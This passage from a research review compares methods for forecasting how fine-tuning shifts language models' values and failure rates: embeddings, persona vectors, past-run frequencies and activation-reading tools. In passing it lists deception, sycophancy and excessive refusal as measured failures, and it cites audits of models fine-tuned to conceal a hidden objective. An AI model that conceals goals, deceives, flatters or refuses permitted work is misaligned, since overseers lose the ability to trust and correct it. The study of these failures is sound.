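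To test the models, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. Another language model scored how well each action fitted a given value. Let $a$ be the average score for a value before training and $a'$ the score afterwards. The transfer from the trained value $v_1$ to the tested value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

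$G$ is 0.5 for a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which closes half of the remaining gap, and −0.5 for a fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Unlike the transferability score's target, $G$ keeps the direction of the change. Training had the intended effect on the trained value itself, with an average $G$ between 0.26 and 0.42 in all eight combinations of model and method.

Each of the five forecasting methods represents a value as a vector. The forecast for a pair of values is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

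- **Description embeddings** come from a text-embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning. The text is the value's definition.
- **Behaviour embeddings** come from the same network, applied to answers that follow the value and answers that violate it. The vector is the average difference between the two.
- **Persona vectors** are the average difference in the original model's activations between the same two kinds of answer.
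- **Gradient directions** show how DPO on those answers would push the model's activations.
- **Weight differences** come from briefly fine-tuning one copy of the model to follow the value and another to violate it, then subtracting their weights.

Description embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual transfer, while the best methods using activations reached 0.45. Two values with similar definitions can evidently lead a model to behave differently. Topic similarity also failed as a predictor in other experiments.

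Behaviour embeddings, which can be calculated from a model's answers without access to its internals, reached correlations of roughly 0.30 to 0.37, depending on the model and training method. Most of the improvement over descriptions therefore came from using examples of behaviour. Activations added about 0.1 more. A correlation of 0.45 explains about 20% of the variation in ranks, and one of 0.34 explains about 12%.

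When Liu and colleagues recalculated the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of general examples, persona vectors improved slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and gradient directions got significantly worse. The researchers suggest this is because general examples show a sharper contrast between following a value and violating it.

Persona vectors had some success predicting another outcome, whether a model returns to its trained values after a reply that violates them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values each, then inserted such a reply into its conversations. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values (correlation 0.43). The correlation for description embeddings was 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero.

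### The limit on symmetric forecasts

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture one-way transfer. Suppose training on honesty raises a model's caution by 0.4, while training on caution leaves its honesty unchanged. Even with the right scale, the best prediction from cosine similarity is 0.2 in both directions, which is off by 0.2 each time.

Liu and colleagues tested how much asymmetry in transfer matters by making the transfer matrix symmetric and correlating the result with the original. The average correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the upper limit for any symmetric forecast.

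That figure makes transfer look more symmetric than it is. Suppose a symmetric matrix averages each entry with its counterpart in the other direction. Half of every entry then comes from the value it is supposed to match, so even if the two directions were completely unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.71. In general, if the two directions have a correlation of $c$ and vary equally, the ceiling is

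$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

A ceiling of 0.89 implies that $c$ is only about 0.58. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and only approximate for ranks, but the result suggests that much of the transfer between values runs mainly one way. Persona vectors reach a correlation of 0.45, only about half of what a symmetric forecast could reach, so symmetry isn't their main limitation.

The same data show how much better another model's results would have done. Liu and colleagues compared the transfer matrices from their eight combinations of model and method:

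| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation with actual transfer |
|---|---|
| Another model trained by the same method | 0.87–0.94 |
| A model trained by the other method | 0.58–0.69 |
| Best activation-based methods | 0.45 |
| Embeddings of example behaviour | about 0.30–0.37 |
| Embeddings of descriptions | 0.05 |

Results from small models also carried over to large ones. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's matrix correlated with the 32-billion-parameter model's at 0.93 after DPO and 0.91 after SFT. A developer could have learned far more about the large model by training the small one on all 49 values than by using any internal measure.

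These correlations are much stronger than those between Llama and Qwen, and they don't depend on a single outlier. Part of the agreement may still arise because some values rise after almost any training and others fall. Two matrices would then agree even if neither contained information about particular pairs. Subtracting each tested value's average before comparing the matrices would show how much agreement remains, but Liu and colleagues don't report that figure for any of the forecasts.

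### Reading the training data

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and excessive refusal. Each dataset has about 1,000 examples. Some contain a narrow flaw in one subject, such as overconfident financial predictions. Others contain ordinary questions and answers, or real post-training data to which the researchers added flawed examples.

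The test for each failure was a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, with 20 answers sampled per question. Nearly any training moves scores on these questions a little, so a failure counts as having increased only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

The test set has 426 cases, of which 95 are increases. It pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, and the main forecasting system had no fine-tuning results from any of them.

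That system has four inputs:

1. How often this failure increased in earlier runs.
2. How consistently the data push a model toward this failure. A language model judges this after another has searched the dataset and written a short report.
3. The highest such rating the dataset received for any failure, as a sign of broad harm.
4. How often the target model already shows the failure before fine-tuning.

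A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the four. The table compares it with other forecasts:

| Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Frontier models shown 100 training examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.68 |
| How often each failure increased in earlier runs | 0.71 |
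| Frontier models also shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| Earlier runs and the target's original behaviour | 0.74 |
| All four inputs, combined by a frontier model | 0.79 |
| All four inputs, combined by logistic regression | 0.80 |

Predicting failures from their past frequency alone works better than any frontier model that saw only the data and a description of the target. The full system does better still. When a developer is comparing datasets that might cause a particular failure, reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. When the developer has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failures it will cause, the AUROC is 0.84 with or without reading the data. Past frequency alone gives 0.82 on that second question, which is closer to asking which domains a planned run will damage.

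The system's advantage over weaker models' results is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues gave those results to language models in a table and didn't try them in the logistic regression. When a frontier model combined the system's own four inputs, its probabilities were much less accurate than the regression's, with a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.206 against 0.134. Always forecasting the true overall rate of 22% would score about 0.173. Frontier models may therefore have made poor use of the weaker models' results as well.

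The table of results was also sparse, because Chen and colleagues had not trained every weaker model on every dataset. Liu and colleagues had complete tables and compared the amount of change without a threshold. Their finding that other models' results forecast very well is therefore compatible with the weaker forecasts here.

Chen and colleagues didn't test a forecast that uses activations. They say such methods can't run on proprietary models, which make up much of their test set. But four of the five test models have publicly available weights, so they could have run the comparison on those four to help answer whether a model's activations reveal anything that a careful reading of its training data doesn't.

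### When the text already holds the answer

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether internal tools add anything beyond text alone. The task was to predict the effect of editing a prompt, so the test bears only indirectly on training.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. An automated system found thousands of odd behaviours like this in realistic conversations and ran experiments to find their causes.

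Karvonen and colleagues then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder with a description of each active feature. Another translated activations into ordinary sentences, and the third answered questions about the activations.

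None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model. This held when language models from three families made the predictions, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

The predictors used the tools, which sometimes led them to the right answer but misled them about as often. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under study and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the translated activations contained a statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

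The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits, where researchers fine-tuned a model narrowly to have a secret, such as a hidden objective, and investigators had to discover it. A model trained to conceal something leaves little evidence in its conversations, so examining its activations adds more information. Narrow training may also leave an unusually clear trace. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results from such audits vary with how the model was trained and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

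Internal tools may help someone judging a fine-tuned model find a change that the model's answers conceal. To show that these tools improve a forecast, researchers have to compare them with the best forecast from text alone, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test would have every method forecast the same runs, covering many datasets, several models, and both SFT and RL. Some runs need to improve performance in other domains, to test whether a method can forecast if performance will rise or fall. Repeating some runs with new random seeds would show how much of the variation is unpredictable.

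The outcome should be the signed change in each domain's score, in points, measured with a flexible answer extractor so that changes in format don't count.

The data used to build the forecasts should exclude whole families of datasets, including altered copies. It should also exclude at least one model, as in *Alignment Forecasting*.

Every method should also have to beat the average change in each domain over past runs. One way to score this is

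$$S = 1-\frac{\sum(\Delta-\hat\Delta)^2}{\sum(\Delta-\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the actual change in a domain, $\hat\Delta$ the forecast and $\bar\Delta$ that domain's average in past runs. Suppose earlier runs lowered engineering by 10 points and law by 1 on average, and a new run lowers them by 4 and 7. The averages are off by 6 points each, for a total squared error of 72. A method that forecasts losses of 6 and 5 has a squared error of 8, so $S$ is 0.89. A method that merely repeats the averages scores zero, although it would have a high correlation in any benchmark where engineering usually falls most.

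The predictor should stay the same while its inputs vary, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs and not from a more flexible predictor. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* does this with three sets of inputs: descriptions available before training, signals from a trial run, and both together. In the same design, adding activations, SAE features or persona vectors to the domain averages, one set at a time, would show whether each set contains anything that the easier-to-compute averages lack.

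Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet. Each method's total should include any compute used for past runs, training an autoencoder and generating example answers. If one method needs an hour of computing, the other methods should get an hour too. A trial run could use that hour for as many training steps as possible, followed by a test in every domain. For the comparison to be meaningful, the planned runs would have to be much longer than the mathematics runs by Zhang and colleagues.

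Performance on different domains tends to rise and fall together within a run, so the margin of error should depend on the number of training datasets. Liu and colleagues' matrices each have more than 3,000 entries, but these come from only 49 training datasets.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run such a test. Liu and colleagues come closest. They use signed changes and compare several methods on the same outcomes, but they include no trial runs, no average for each tested value and no accounting of the resources each method uses. Chen and colleagues test on unseen models and datasets and include a strong baseline from past frequencies, but they measure nothing inside the model beyond what its answers reveal. The published results for TuneAhead don't separate its internal measures from its other inputs.
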